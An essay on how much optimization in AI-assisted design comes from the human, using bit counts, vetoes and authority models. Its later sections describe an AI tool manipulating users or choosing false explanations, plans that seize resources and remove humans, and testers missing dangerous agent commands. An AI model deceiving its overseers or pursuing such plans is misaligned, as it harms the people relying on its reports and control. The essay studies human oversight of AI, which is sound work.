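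In 2012, Kutchukian and colleagues found that chemists at Novartis similarly disagreed about which small molecules to choose as starting points for drugs. Statistical models of their choices showed that a typical chemist relied on only one or two of the many properties that could have mattered, such as a molecule's size or number of rings. A program can apply a rule that simple to billions of molecules.

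The best figures come from *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (Choung, Vianello and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind MolSkill, a model that scores molecules as chemists would. In the study, 35 Novartis chemists compared more than 5,000 pairs of molecules and chose the one in each pair they would rather pursue. In two preliminary rounds, agreement between chemists was 0.40 and 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between a chemist's first and second answers to the same question was about 0.6.

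For a choice between two molecules, this means two chemists agreed roughly 66 to 70 percent of the time, and a chemist repeated their own choice about 80 percent of the time. Each choice nominally carries one bit of information, but it provides only about 0.1 bits about what a colleague would have chosen and 0.28 bits about what the same chemist would choose on a second look. Most of that bit therefore reflects who was choosing and when.

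The part of their judgment that chemists share may still be useful. MolSkill learned to predict the chemists' choices moderately well, and its scores correlated at no more than about 0.4 with the properties that chemists' software normally computes. The chemists therefore shared preferences that the standard scores don't capture, and a human pick has to reflect such preferences to add anything to a search. The study doesn't show whether these preferences lead to better drugs, because it compared the chemists with one another and not with how the molecules later performed. Now that a model has learned part of this shared taste, a program can apply it before any chemist sees the list.

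### Work other than picking

Most of what people did in these projects doesn't appear in the table. At General Motors, somebody first had to decide that a seat bracket was worth redesigning. A car has about 30,000 parts, and Quinn said the company wanted to print only those where it would pay. By the option count, singling out one part in 30,000 is worth 14.9 bits, twice as much as choosing among the 150 designs. Choosing the part didn't make the bracket any better, but there would have been no new bracket without that choice. General Motors' *Advanced Software Design Technology Leads GM to Lighter, More Efficient Vehicles* (2018) called the result a proof-of-concept part, so people still had to decide whether to put it in a car.

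People also set requirements, and often revise them. Saadi and Yang (2023), in *Generative Design*, interviewed six practising and student designers who used commercial tools of this kind. The designers spent much of their effort translating a design problem into inputs for the software. They ran it, looked at the results, changed the inputs and ran it again, partly to improve measurable qualities such as weight and partly to get shapes they liked. In the process they came to understand the problem better, and some then designed the part by conventional means, using the computed shapes only as guidance. Six interviews can't show how common this is, but these designers described doing much more than picking one option at the end of a search.

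An engineer can supply more selection by changing a requirement than by picking one of the proposed designs. Suppose an engineer looks at four brackets, notices that none could be cast in a mould, and adds casting to the requirements. If one in eight of the program's designs can be cast, the new requirement supplies 3 bits of selection to every bracket the program proposes from then on, while picking one of the original four could supply at most 2 bits. The engineer wouldn't have thought of the requirement without seeing the four brackets, so they were useful even though none could be cast. Whether the search that follows counts as the engineer's optimizing is a separate question.

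Protein designers set requirements too. In its prompt, Anthropic asked for new designs and, as a secondary aim, for binders that would also attach to the corresponding protein in animals, which makes animal testing easier. The laboratories tested 233 of the binders on the mouse version of their target, and 130 attached. Some would have attached even if Anthropic hadn't asked for this, because the human and mouse versions of a protein are often similar.

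After the tests, people also decided what counted as a success. Anthropic had picked 16 targets, but it left one out of the results because the target protein clumped together and stuck to everything, which made the measurements meaningless. It classed a binder as high-affinity only if it bound tightly enough to pass a strict threshold, and at least six targets had a binder that did. People set that threshold, and a stricter one would make the laboratory's cut larger in bits without any change to the proteins or the instruments.

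## Is a search for a goal the human set the human's own optimization?

An engineer who adds a requirement changes every bracket the program proposes from then on. Many people would go further and say that the search itself is the engineer's own optimizing, because the engineer chose what the program looks for. In the argument that the AI does most of the optimizing, the engineer's contribution is only the final choice among four brackets. People who see the search as the engineer's own would reply that the engineer made the more important selection before it began.

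The engineer's choice of goal must contribute something. The program's 31 bits measure how highly its designs rank by the engineer's requirements. If the program had searched equally hard for the best coat hook, its designs would have been about as good as random shapes at holding a pump.

The Shapley value gives a rough estimate of how much the goal contributes. Suppose the program can reach the best trillionth of the space, worth 40 bits, but achieves nothing useful without the engineer's requirements. If the engineer can state requirements but can't design anything, the engineer also achieves nothing alone, so each gets 20 bits. If the engineer could have reached the best billionth alone, worth 30 bits, the engineer gets 35 bits and the program gets 5. Both divisions assume that nobody else would have supplied the requirements. The engineer's share shrinks if the client could have entered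 the loads just as well.

### A small selection that controls a large one

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) treated all design as selection. A customer who buys one of three radios, a designer who chooses one of three circuits and a listener who turns a switch to one of three positions each make a selection of log2 3, or about 1.6, bits. He suggested measuring a selection by imagining that the designer has to send every decision by telephone, and counting the information that must pass along the line.

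Suppose the engineer sends ten numbers for the loads, the bolt positions and the weight limit, each to one part in a thousand. That takes about 100 bits. The program chooses among only 2^33 shapes, so the engineer could have identified the best bracket with 33 bits, by sending its serial number. The engineer sends the longer message because they don't know which bracket is best. The requirements determine that, so the search adds no information about what the engineer wants, but it is still needed to find the bracket.

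In one exercise, Ashby asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. Choosing the shade of each of its 15,000 printed dots from ten possible shades takes about 50,000 bits. A queen who approves one of three finished designs supplies 1.6 bits. Both figures are right, because each measures a choice from a different set of alternatives. But the 1.6 bits don't count anything the queen asked for before the artists started, such as a portrait of herself.

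Ashby also explained why selecting by groups is so quick. He imagined looking for one particular atom among the roughly 10^73 in the visible universe. Testing a million atoms a second would take far too long, but asking once a second which half of the remaining atoms contains the right one would take just over four minutes. A weight limit likewise rules out billions of brackets at once. But every question in Ashby's example gets an immediate answer, whereas somebody still has to search for the lightest bracket after an engineer asks for it in a few words.

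Ashby was mainly interested in how a small selection can control a much larger one. He compared this to a crane, where the driver only moves the controls and coal or oil supplies the energy to lift the load. A thermostat amplifies selection in a similar way. If a water bath needs warming or cooling 100 times a day, controlling its temperature takes 36,500 one-bit selections a year. If making the thermostat takes 1,000 bits, then over a year it amplifies its maker's selection about 36 times. Ashby thought that solving problems was largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of "appropriate selection", so he concluded that people could amplify intelligence as they amplify physical power.

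Krippendorff's *Intelligence Amplification* summarizes how such an amplifier would work. One part of the machine generates possible actions, and another selects among them until one meets a criterion set from outside. People choose the criterion and build the machine, but they don't need to know all the possibilities it will consider. In the bracket example, the engineer chooses the criterion and the programmers build the machine.

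However, Ashby didn't think that all of the amplified selection came from the person. He held that the total can never exceed the sum of the separate selections, so something else has to supply the rest, as coal supplies the power for a crane. He thought the designer of a crane should remember that it doesn't really amplify anything, while the user should treat it as if it did. His theory therefore supports both sides, because the engineer controls the search and the program supplies most of the selection.

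Another of Ashby's examples is a problem for the view that whoever set the goal deserves all the credit. Twenty mechanics look after machines that regulate the air in 2,000 rooms, and a doctor keeps the mechanics healthy. Ashby noted that the doctor might claim to regulate the rooms too. Similarly, a manager decided that the pump should hang on that wall, so if setting the goal makes the search the engineer's own, it also seems to make the engineer's work the manager's. One way to avoid this is to credit each person only with the features that would have been different if that person had wanted something else. The manager then gets credit for there being a bracket at all, and the engineer for its lightness.

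### One bit that unlocks many

A small amount of information can allow far more optimization than its size suggests. The simplest case to start from is a lamp that is on whenever two switches are in different positions. Someone who can flip one switch but can't see the other has no control over the lamp, which will be on half the time whatever they do. Seeing the other switch gives them one bit of information and, with it, one bit of control, because they can then turn the lamp on or off at will.

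One bit of observation can give more than one bit of control. Imagine a panel with a million switches, each of which sets one lamp. The panel works only if the user first turns a key the right way, left or right. A user who knows which way to turn the key has a million bits of control. A user who has to guess gets a working panel half the time, and so has half a million bits on average. Knowing the right direction is one bit of information, and it adds half a million bits of control. If the panel needs a 50-bit password instead of a key, a user who guesses has about a billionth of a bit of control on average, so knowing the 50 bits of the password adds almost the full million.

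An engineer's goal can work like the key. Suppose the program has a setting that either maximizes or minimizes the score. If a coin toss decides the setting, the program returns either the best four of 8.6 billion shapes or the worst four, which averages about 15.5 bits of optimization power. If the engineer chooses the right setting, the program delivers 31 bits, so the engineer's one-bit choice adds about 15.5. Replacing the engineer's final pick with a random one would hardly change the bracket's score.

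Pressing one key can light a million lamps only because somebody has already wired the key to them. In the same way, a person who supplies one crucial bit may control a great deal of optimization that other people and machines have supplied.

### Does a machine only carry out its programmer's intentions?

In 1960, two pioneers of computing disagreed in *Science* about whether a machine can go beyond what its programmers put into it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that it can. His main evidence was checkers programs that reviewed their past games and adjusted how much weight they gave to features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat its programmer. The programmer had chosen the features, but Wiener thought the program showed originality in its tactics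 and in how it weighted those features.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied that September. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (excerpted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from those by the programmer's rules.

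Suppose the engineer asks for a light bracket and the program hollows out the middle. The engineer never thought of a hollow bracket, but the program made it hollow only because that saves weight. On Samuel's view, hollowing the bracket is a subsidiary intention, derived from the engineer's intention to make it light. In the same way, Samuel set the program the aim of winning at checkers, and it derived from that aim the moves that beat him.

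Wiener could have accepted this, because his warnings didn't depend on machines having purposes of their own. He feared that people would describe their purposes incompletely, and that machines would act too fast for anyone to step in. In one of his examples, a factory owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and may go bankrupt before learning that nobody wants the bottles. The owner set the goal but didn't want unsaleable bottles. A search therefore belongs to the person who set its goal only as far as the stated goal matches the real one. In the earlier example where the score had a correlation of 0.5 with the engineer's wishes, the program's 33 bits came to only 11 when measured by the engineer's own ranking.

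Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified. He pointed out that Wiener had been much calmer in 1952, partly because Wiener thought computers would always be severely limited. Samuel's argument also fits the machines of its time, which followed rules that people had written. The developers of a language model decide how to train it but don't write the rules by which it chooses each word.

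### Who beat Kasparov?

Chess raises the same question about credit. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. People tend to admire the programmers once for building the machine, not again for every game it wins. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky treats impressiveness as different from optimization power and more complicated, so this admiration may not settle the credit in the programmers' favour.

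In *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2001) argued that Deep Blue, not its programmers, deserved the credit for beating Kasparov, because none of them could have produced a winning game against him. The programmers had done much of the analysis for Deep Blue in advance, but Kasparov had also inherited a vast amount of work from earlier players, coaches and books, so if inherited work disqualified Deep Blue, it would disqualify him too.

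For Dennett, authorship depends on where the design work happened. He imagines a Dr Frankenstein who builds a machine called Spakesheare, which types out a play called *Spamlet*. Frankenstein is the author if he stored the finished play in the machine, even if the machine corrects the spelling. But if he gives Spakesheare invented memories and a strong desire to write a play, and it tries out and discards ideas until it has one, then Spakesheare has done most of the design work. This is so even though Frankenstein set the goal, because he couldn't have foreseen the play.

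By this test, the bracket program is the author of the bracket. The test doesn't settle who directed the work, since a patron who commissions a portrait decides whom it shows without painting it. Dennett didn't expect to find a sharp natural line between creators and their helpers, but he thought people could make conventions for machines like those they have long used to separate Rubens's work from his studio's.

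Part of the address is a reply to John Searle, a philosopher who argued that running a program can't by itself give a machine real understanding. If Searle was right, only people wanted Deep Blue to win. That would support the claim that the goal was human, but it wouldn't reduce the machine's share of the optimization, because a result can be improbably good whether or not the thing that found it understood anything.

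### What a short prompt leaves open

A chess program has to win, and a bracket has to be strong and light, but people often ask AI systems for things in much vaguer terms. In *The Dearth of the Author in AI-Supported Writing*, Kreminski (2024) describes how, when a tool lets people produce a lot of text while making few creative decisions, the text can express little of what they meant. Kreminski calls this "the dearth of the author".

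In *Endless Forms Most Similar*, Kreminski (2025) roughly counts the decisions that go into a piece of writing. Someone who writes 1,500 words without AI makes about 1,500 word choices, minus a few that grammar forces, and usually many larger choices too. Someone who types "write me a story about a cat pirate" makes only a handful, and the system makes the rest. At Gwern's rate for image prompts, those eight words supply at most about 20 bits. A 1,500-word story at 4 bits per word contains 6,000 bits, so the prompt accounts for at most about a third of one percent.

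The system also makes those decisions in much the same way for everybody, because all its users share the same model and only their prompts and the random numbers can make one story differ from another. In Kreminski's illustration, four images from the prompt "cat pirate" show little more than a typical cat as a typical pirate, while three images from more detailed prompts suggest particular settings and stories. Researchers who generate content for games call a related problem "10,000 bowls of oatmeal", because a program can arrange the oats differently in every bowl and the bowls will still look alike to people.

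If two people with quite different ideas of a cat pirate each ask an AI for a story about one and get nearly the same story, their wishes can't explain most of what is in it. This is a serious problem for the view that a search for a goal the human set is the human's own optimization.

People can put more of their own intentions into AI art by choosing among many images. Kreminski notes that some artists reject dozens before accepting one. But the last image is about as large and detailed as the first, so viewers can't see how much selection went into it. This may be why many people call AI art soulless while some of the artists find the charge baffling.

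Another remedy is to add random words to the prompt. This makes the results more varied, but the variety doesn't come from the user, who has less control. The system could also try to infer what the user wants, but if it guesses too early, the user may settle on the guess and lose an idea that was still forming.

### How much of a text the prompt explains

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose a way to put a number on the human's part. Let x be what the person typed and y the text that came back. I(y) is the surprisal of the text, which is the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability that the model would produce it with no prompt. I(y|x) is the surprisal when the model has the prompt. The difference between them, I(x;y), is the part of the surprisal that the prompt explains, and

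human contribution = I(x;y) ÷ I(y)

If a story has 1,000 bits of surprisal without the prompt and 800 with it, the human contribution is 20 percent.

To test the measure, Xie and colleagues had language models polish complete texts or write new ones from a summary, a title or a subject. The measured human contribution generally fell in that order. Annotators then compared 1,500 pairs of samples, each a prompt with its output, and judged which sample in each pair involved more human contribution. Their judgments matched the measure for 95.93 percent of the pairs. The test was fairly easy, because it included only pairs whose measured contributions differed by more than 10 percentage points. Most of the mismatches were among pairs that differed by less than 20 points.

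Xie and colleagues also scored real ChatGPT conversations, using the open model Llama-3 to estimate the probabilities. One request to edit a text scored 92.86 percent, and one request for creative writing scored 16.14 percent.

The method works only for text, and it leaves out selecting, editing and compiling, which Xie and colleagues acknowledge can be significant creative work. Someone who generates a hundred stories, picks the best and rewrites its ending would get credit only for the prompt. The engineer's choice among four brackets wouldn't count at all. Xie and colleagues also warn against equating information with creativity or originality. A dull report pasted in for polishing could score above 90 percent.

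The measure gives odd results when the question determines the answer. Suppose a person asks for the prime factors of 8,633, and the reply "89 and 97" has 20 bits of surprisal without the prompt. If a weak model finds this answer once in a thousand attempts, the reply has about 10 bits of surprisal given the prompt, so the measure puts the human contribution at 50 percent. If a strong model always finds it, the reply has no surprisal given the prompt, and the human contribution rises to 100 percent. The person's score doubles for the same question because the second model is better at arithmetic.

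The same would happen with the bracket if the program always returned the same design for the same requirements. The requirements would then explain the design completely, and the engineer's contribution would be 100 percent. By the earlier bit count, the program did 94 percent of the optimizing. The two figures are compatible, because the program still had to find the design that the requirements determined.

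### When the goal settles what matters

The claim that the search is the human's own is most convincing when the goal covers everything the person cares about, because people still direct their work when something else makes the decisions they don't care about. An engineer who wants only the lightest bracket that will hold the pump gets exactly that. The program also decides where each curve runs, but the engineer would have been just as happy with any other curve of the same weight and strength.

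Every wish the goal leaves out weakens the claim, and picking from a short list can make up for only a few of them. Suppose the engineer has some yes-or-no wishes that aren't in the requirements, such as room for a spanner, and each proposal has an independent 50 percent chance of meeting each one.

| Wishes missing from the requirements | Chance that at least one of four proposals meets them all |
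|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 94% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.4% |

If the requirements leave out only one or two of the engineer's wishes, the engineer can usually still get the right bracket by choosing among the proposals, but if ten are left out, the engineer will almost certainly have to accept some features they don't want.

A prompt asking for a story about a cat pirate leaves open far more than ten things that a novelist might care about. A web designer who just needs text to test a page layout cares about none of them. If both type the same prompt and get the same story, the designer has directed everything that matters to them, while the novelist has directed very little.

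People don't always know in advance what they care about. A mathematician might ask for a proof of a theorem, thinking any correct proof will do. After receiving a proof with 10,000 machine-checked steps, they may realize they wanted to understand why the theorem is true.

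## What control does a veto give that bits do not measure?

An engineer who can't describe the ideal bracket may still see that a proposed one would let the pump fall. A *veto* is the power to reject a proposal and use a known default instead, such as the bracket already on the wall.

Suppose that 1 percent of the program's proposals are disastrous, and that the engineer catches 90 percent of those and never rejects a sound one. The veto removes 0.9 percent of all proposals, so it supplies log2(1/0.991), or 0.013 bits. Picking the best of four brackets supplies 0.92 bits, about 70 times as much. Yet the veto cuts the risk of disaster from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent.

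The bit count is low because it measures the proportional change in the chance of success, which rises only from 99 to 99.9 percent. The same logarithm applied to the chance of failure, which falls from 1 to 0.1 percent, would give 3.3 bits. Over 100 brackets, the veto supplies 1.3 bits but lowers the chance of at least one disaster from 63 percent to 10 percent.

### What the rare case costs

Bits also don't measure stakes. If the engineer instead rejected the ugliest 0.9 percent of brackets, that veto would also supply 0.013 bits. We can see the difference between the two vetoes only when we put a value on the outcomes. Suppose a sound new bracket saves the firm €100 compared with the old one, and a disastrous one costs it €50,000.

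| What the firm does | Average result per bracket |
|---|---|
| Keeps the old bracket | €0 |
| Installs every proposal | −€401 |
| Installs what the engineer passes | +€49 |

The veto improves the average result by €450 compared with installing everything. If the savings from sound brackets have a standard deviation of €20, picking the best of four sound ones adds only about €21.

Decision theorists call the worth of an inspection like this the value of information. *Information Systems in Management Science* defines it as the value of the business outcome with the information minus the value without it, and warns that this definition is extremely difficult to apply to real situations. One reason is that applying it requires working out what people would have done without the information. The inspection is worth €450 to a firm that would otherwise have had to install the program's brackets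 and lose €401 on each, but only €49 to a firm that would have kept its old brackets.

The €49 also depends on how well the engineer inspects. If the engineer catches fewer than about 80 percent of the disasters, the firm is better off keeping the old bracket. Rejecting half of the sound brackets by mistake would also eliminate the gain.

### One hint at the right moment

A chess experiment measured a large benefit from a few bits. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two weak copies of the chess program Stockfish play each other while a copy stronger than the world champion analyzed the game. The strong copy could choose White's move, but only a fixed number of times. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and each average score comes from a million games.

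| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One move at a random moment | 0.512 |
| Five moves at random moments | 0.585 |
| One move at a well-chosen moment | 0.705 |
| Two moves at well-chosen moments | 0.822 |

With about 30 legal moves, a hint carries at most 5 bits, while White's moves over a 40-move game could carry about 200. A hint raises the score by 0.19 if it comes at the right moment, but has no effect at a random one, because the weak player would often have found a good enough move anyway. Picking one moment out of 40 takes up to another 5.3 bits, so the whole intervention is still only about 10 bits.

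The helper chose when to give a hint by comparing the gain from giving it now with the expected gain from waiting. Keren estimates that the same hints would help human players less, since they win less reliably from good positions, but would still raise their score to about 0.63.

The helper could do this because it examined every position and understood the game far better than the player. A person who supervises a strong AI may be in the opposite situation, with the right to step in but no way to tell when it matters.

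### What the veto falls back on

A veto works only if the person can recognize a bad proposal and has time to look for it. The person also needs an acceptable default to fall back on, and has to make different mistakes from the AI's.

Political scientists have studied the default most closely. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who wants the largest possible budget and puts a single proposal to the voters. If the voters reject it, spending falls back to a level fixed by law. The worse that fallback is for the voters, the larger the budget the official can get approved. Voters who would otherwise have no school will approve a school budget much larger than they want.

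The same reasoning applies to brackets. Suppose the engineer wants a bracket 10 mm thick and judges others by their distance from 10, while the program's score favours 2 mm. If the old bracket is 13 mm thick, the engineer will accept anything from 7 to 13 mm, and a program that can predict this will propose 7 mm. If the old bracket is 18 mm thick, the engineer will accept even 2 mm, so the program will propose the same bracket as it would without a veto.

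In the first case the engineer never rejects a proposal, so the veto counts as zero bits. Yet it makes the bracket 5 mm thicker than the program would have made it without the veto. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) draws a general lesson from models of presidents and legislatures: when everyone knows everyone else's preferences, vetoes never happen, so we can't infer how powerful a veto is from how often people use it.

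This control requires a proposer that anticipates rejection. An ordinary bracket program doesn't anticipate it, but a generator that learns from its users' rejections, like Cursor's Tab, comes closer.

In this model, a veto can also guarantee very little. The 7 mm bracket is exactly as far from the engineer's ideal as the default bracket, so the engineer ends up no better off. Asking for another proposal may not help either. Cameron and McCarty report a proof that, with full information, a proposer who can make repeated offers makes the same offer every time. A firm that wants more from its veto could improve the default, for instance by keeping a designer who can still draw a decent bracket by hand.

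### When the proposals share a fault

A list of four proposals gives less protection when the proposals share faults. If each is bad with probability 0.1, all four are bad once in 10,000 times (0.1^4) when their faults are independent, but one time in ten when their faults are fully shared.

Even a small correlation greatly raises the chance that all four are bad. If the four are either all good or all bad in a tenth of cases and independent in the rest, all four are bad about 1 percent of the time, a hundred times as often as under full independence.

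Taking proposals from different AI systems helps less than one might hope, because the systems tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while the figure for human forecasters is roughly 0.1 to 0.3. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three forecasts reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones, compared with about 2.1 at a correlation of 0.2.

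*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. These results come from older models, but if the trend has continued, the overlap is now greater.

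Choosing among four brackets doesn't help if all four share a fault, but an engineer who recognizes the fault can refuse them all. If the engineer has a 90 percent chance of recognizing it, being able to refuse cuts the risk of accepting a faulty bracket from one in ten to one in a hundred.

### The right to refuse and the knowledge to use it

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but limited control over what it does.

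In their model, a principal can always overrule a subordinate who recommends a project. With probability p, the principal learns what every project would yield and chooses the best one, which earns a profit of B. Otherwise the principal depends on the subordinate, who knows the projects with probability q and recommends a personal favourite. That favourite earns the principal a fraction a of B on average, so

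principal's expected profit = p·B + (1 − p)·q·a·B − cost of learning

A principal who has learned nothing about the projects approves the subordinate's recommendation, because choosing another project blindly could turn out much worse, so the subordinate has real authority. If the engineer is the principal and properly understands one proposal in ten, the program has real authority over the other nine.

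This kind of ratifying is rational. By the formula, raising p by one percentage point earns the principal an extra 0.01 × (1 − q·a) × B. If B is €1,000 and the program always knows the projects, the gain is €4 when a is 0.6 and €1 when a is 0.9. The better the program serves the engineer, the less the engineer gains by checking its work, and the more real authority passes to the program. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgent decisions have the same effect, since both leave the principal less time to learn.

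However, the model assumes that the subordinate's favourite project is, on average, better for the principal than doing nothing. The program whose disasters cost €50,000 doesn't meet that condition, so an engineer who can't check its proposals should refuse them all.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the right to sign off.

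### How often people reject wrong advice

Recent experiments suggest that many people with a veto hardly use it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of a coding tool that asks permission before running commands. The company hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time, and the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. If an engineer caught 13.6 percent of disastrous brackets, the firm would lose €333 per bracket.

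An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers rejected 137 of those (15 percent), but only 6 of the 116 that the check missed (5 percent), so they did little to make up for its mistakes. Using both would have let through 10.4 percent of the commands, compared with 11.0 percent for the check alone. However, the testers had none of their own work at risk, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most permission requests with the automatic check.

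In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of the tool's permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them. Plans probably need changing more often than single commands do. People may also pay more attention to a decision that comes up once than to one that comes up a hundred times a day.

Results on reasoning puzzles are similar. Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, let people consult a chatbot secretly set up to give a confident wrong answer about half the time. Those who consulted it rejected its wrong answers 20.2 percent of the time. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw points out that AI shows few signs of doubt, whereas a human adviser's hesitation prompts people to question the advice.

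In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group. They also accepted correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. But people often don't get feedback after every decision, and an engineer may wait a year to find out that a bracket cracks.

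Expertise only partly helps people reject wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

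People seem to resist wrong advice better if they have to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked people to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then showed them a recommendation and let them change their answer. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimate that members of the public switched to wrong AI advice 18.2 percent of the time, while cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so 8.3 percent of the time.

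However, people can keep their first answer without recognizing that the advice is wrong. In practice rounds, the public identified only 52 percent of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, while the cadets identified 77 percent. Some of the public's resistance to wrong advice was therefore probably stubbornness or luck.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimating the percentage of tumour cells in a sample also gave their own answer first. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed a correct judgment to a wrong one 38 times (7 percent), and the advice led them to correct a mistake 29 times. Time pressure didn't change how often the advice misled them, but it made the resulting errors larger.

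The control a veto gives also depends on how much effort it takes to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's data labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. An engineer who can approve a bracket with a click but has to write a report to reject one will probably reject fewer bad brackets.

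## Does a human choice remove the dangers in a strongly optimized plan?

The engineer's veto works because only one bracket in a hundred is disastrous and the engineer usually recognizes it. Some AI safety researchers expect much worse odds when people ask an AI for a plan to reach a very ambitious goal, such as curing cancer. If nearly every plan that would succeed is dangerous, a short list will almost always contain only dangerous plans.

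### Why the danger might lie in the plan

Yudkowsky holds this view, as do Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bensinger states it most directly in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. His example is a plan to invent fast whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain that runs at high speed. If a plan were drawn at random from all the possible written plans that would succeed, weighted by length, Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

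He reasons that a task this hard usually requires gaining enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats, almost whatever its goal. People could be a threat because they might build a rival AI, and their food, water and bodies are resources. The consequences are the same even if a person reads the plan, approves it and carries out every step by hand.

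Bensinger claims this only of the vast majority of successful plans. Like the bracket program's 40 bits, his claim depends on a baseline, here a random draw from all the plans anyone could write. No AI draws its plans that way, so Bensinger adds that current methods are on track to produce systems whose plans resemble random draws more than the plans of brilliant humans. He isn't reassured by training on human text, because a system can predict people or clouds without resembling them.

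This step is open to dispute. A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* pointed out that training a neural network strongly favours simple solutions, so it doesn't sample evenly from all the solutions that perform well, though the commenter wasn't sure how much this mattered. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a dialogue about the same worry, one speaker grants that an AI needs some goal-directedness to finish a six-month research project, since it has to break down an objective and revise its plans. But the speaker doubts that this requires one fixed goal that the AI pursues in every context and would seize resources to achieve.

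In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Wentworth's conversation about the cancer cure, one speaker imagines a careful researcher who trains an AI to do things the researcher approves of on reflection. The researcher also works hard to make the AI honest and interpretable. The speaker thinks Yudkowsky would still expect doom once the researcher used the AI for something really hard. Yudkowsky was no more optimistic in 2025, when he and Soares argued in a book that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die.

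### An AI that only proposes

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, for neglecting a safer kind of AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints this part of his critique. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings.

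Karnofsky called such a system a *tool* and contrasted it with an *agent*. Both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool explains the calculation to the user, including the action's likely intermediate effects and the other actions that scored well. Since nothing in the tool's instructions rewards it for having its proposals accepted, Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. He thought a tool could be extremely useful and far safer than an agent. He also thought it should be the default picture of advanced AI, because practically all software could already run this way.

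*Tools versus agents* illustrates the idea with an AI that has to prevent human suffering and finds two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A person who chooses the second plan supplies one bit and saves humanity. But this choice is easy only because each plan is described by its main consequence. A real plan for curing all diseases might run to thousands of pages, and its description might leave out its worst consequence.

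A commenter on Karnofsky's objection illustrated this point with an imaginary program that works out the best way to achieve peace on earth and asks the user to press Enter to carry it out. The user does, and two years later no people are left.

Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky that a tool would need most of the same dangerous parts as an agent. It would have to understand what the user wants, predict the world, search for plans and choose how to explain them. Choosing an explanation is a kind of optimization that acts on the user. If the tool picks explanations that lead to outcomes it scores highly, it may pick false ones. Picking explanations that leave the user with accurate beliefs may instead favour predictions that come true because the user believes them.

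He also doubted that users could check the answers. Someone who asks Deep Blue to explain a pawn move would get a search tree with billions of positions. Someone who asks why a DNA sequence will produce a cancer-curing protein couldn't confirm by thought alone that the protein folds as predicted. Laboratory tests partly get around this problem, as they did for Claude's protein binders, because they can confirm that a protein binds without anyone knowing why. But no laboratory can test a plan that affects the whole world before it is carried out.

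Yudkowsky also predicted that people wouldn't limit themselves to AI tools that leave the decisions to humans. Cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without asking, because human advice is often too expensive or adds too little. He was right, since AI companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that even a well-contained AI that only answers questions could manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or simplify the world to make it easier to predict.

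Neither man settled how much safety the human step adds. Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought a lot about what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but hadn't made much progress on stating it precisely.

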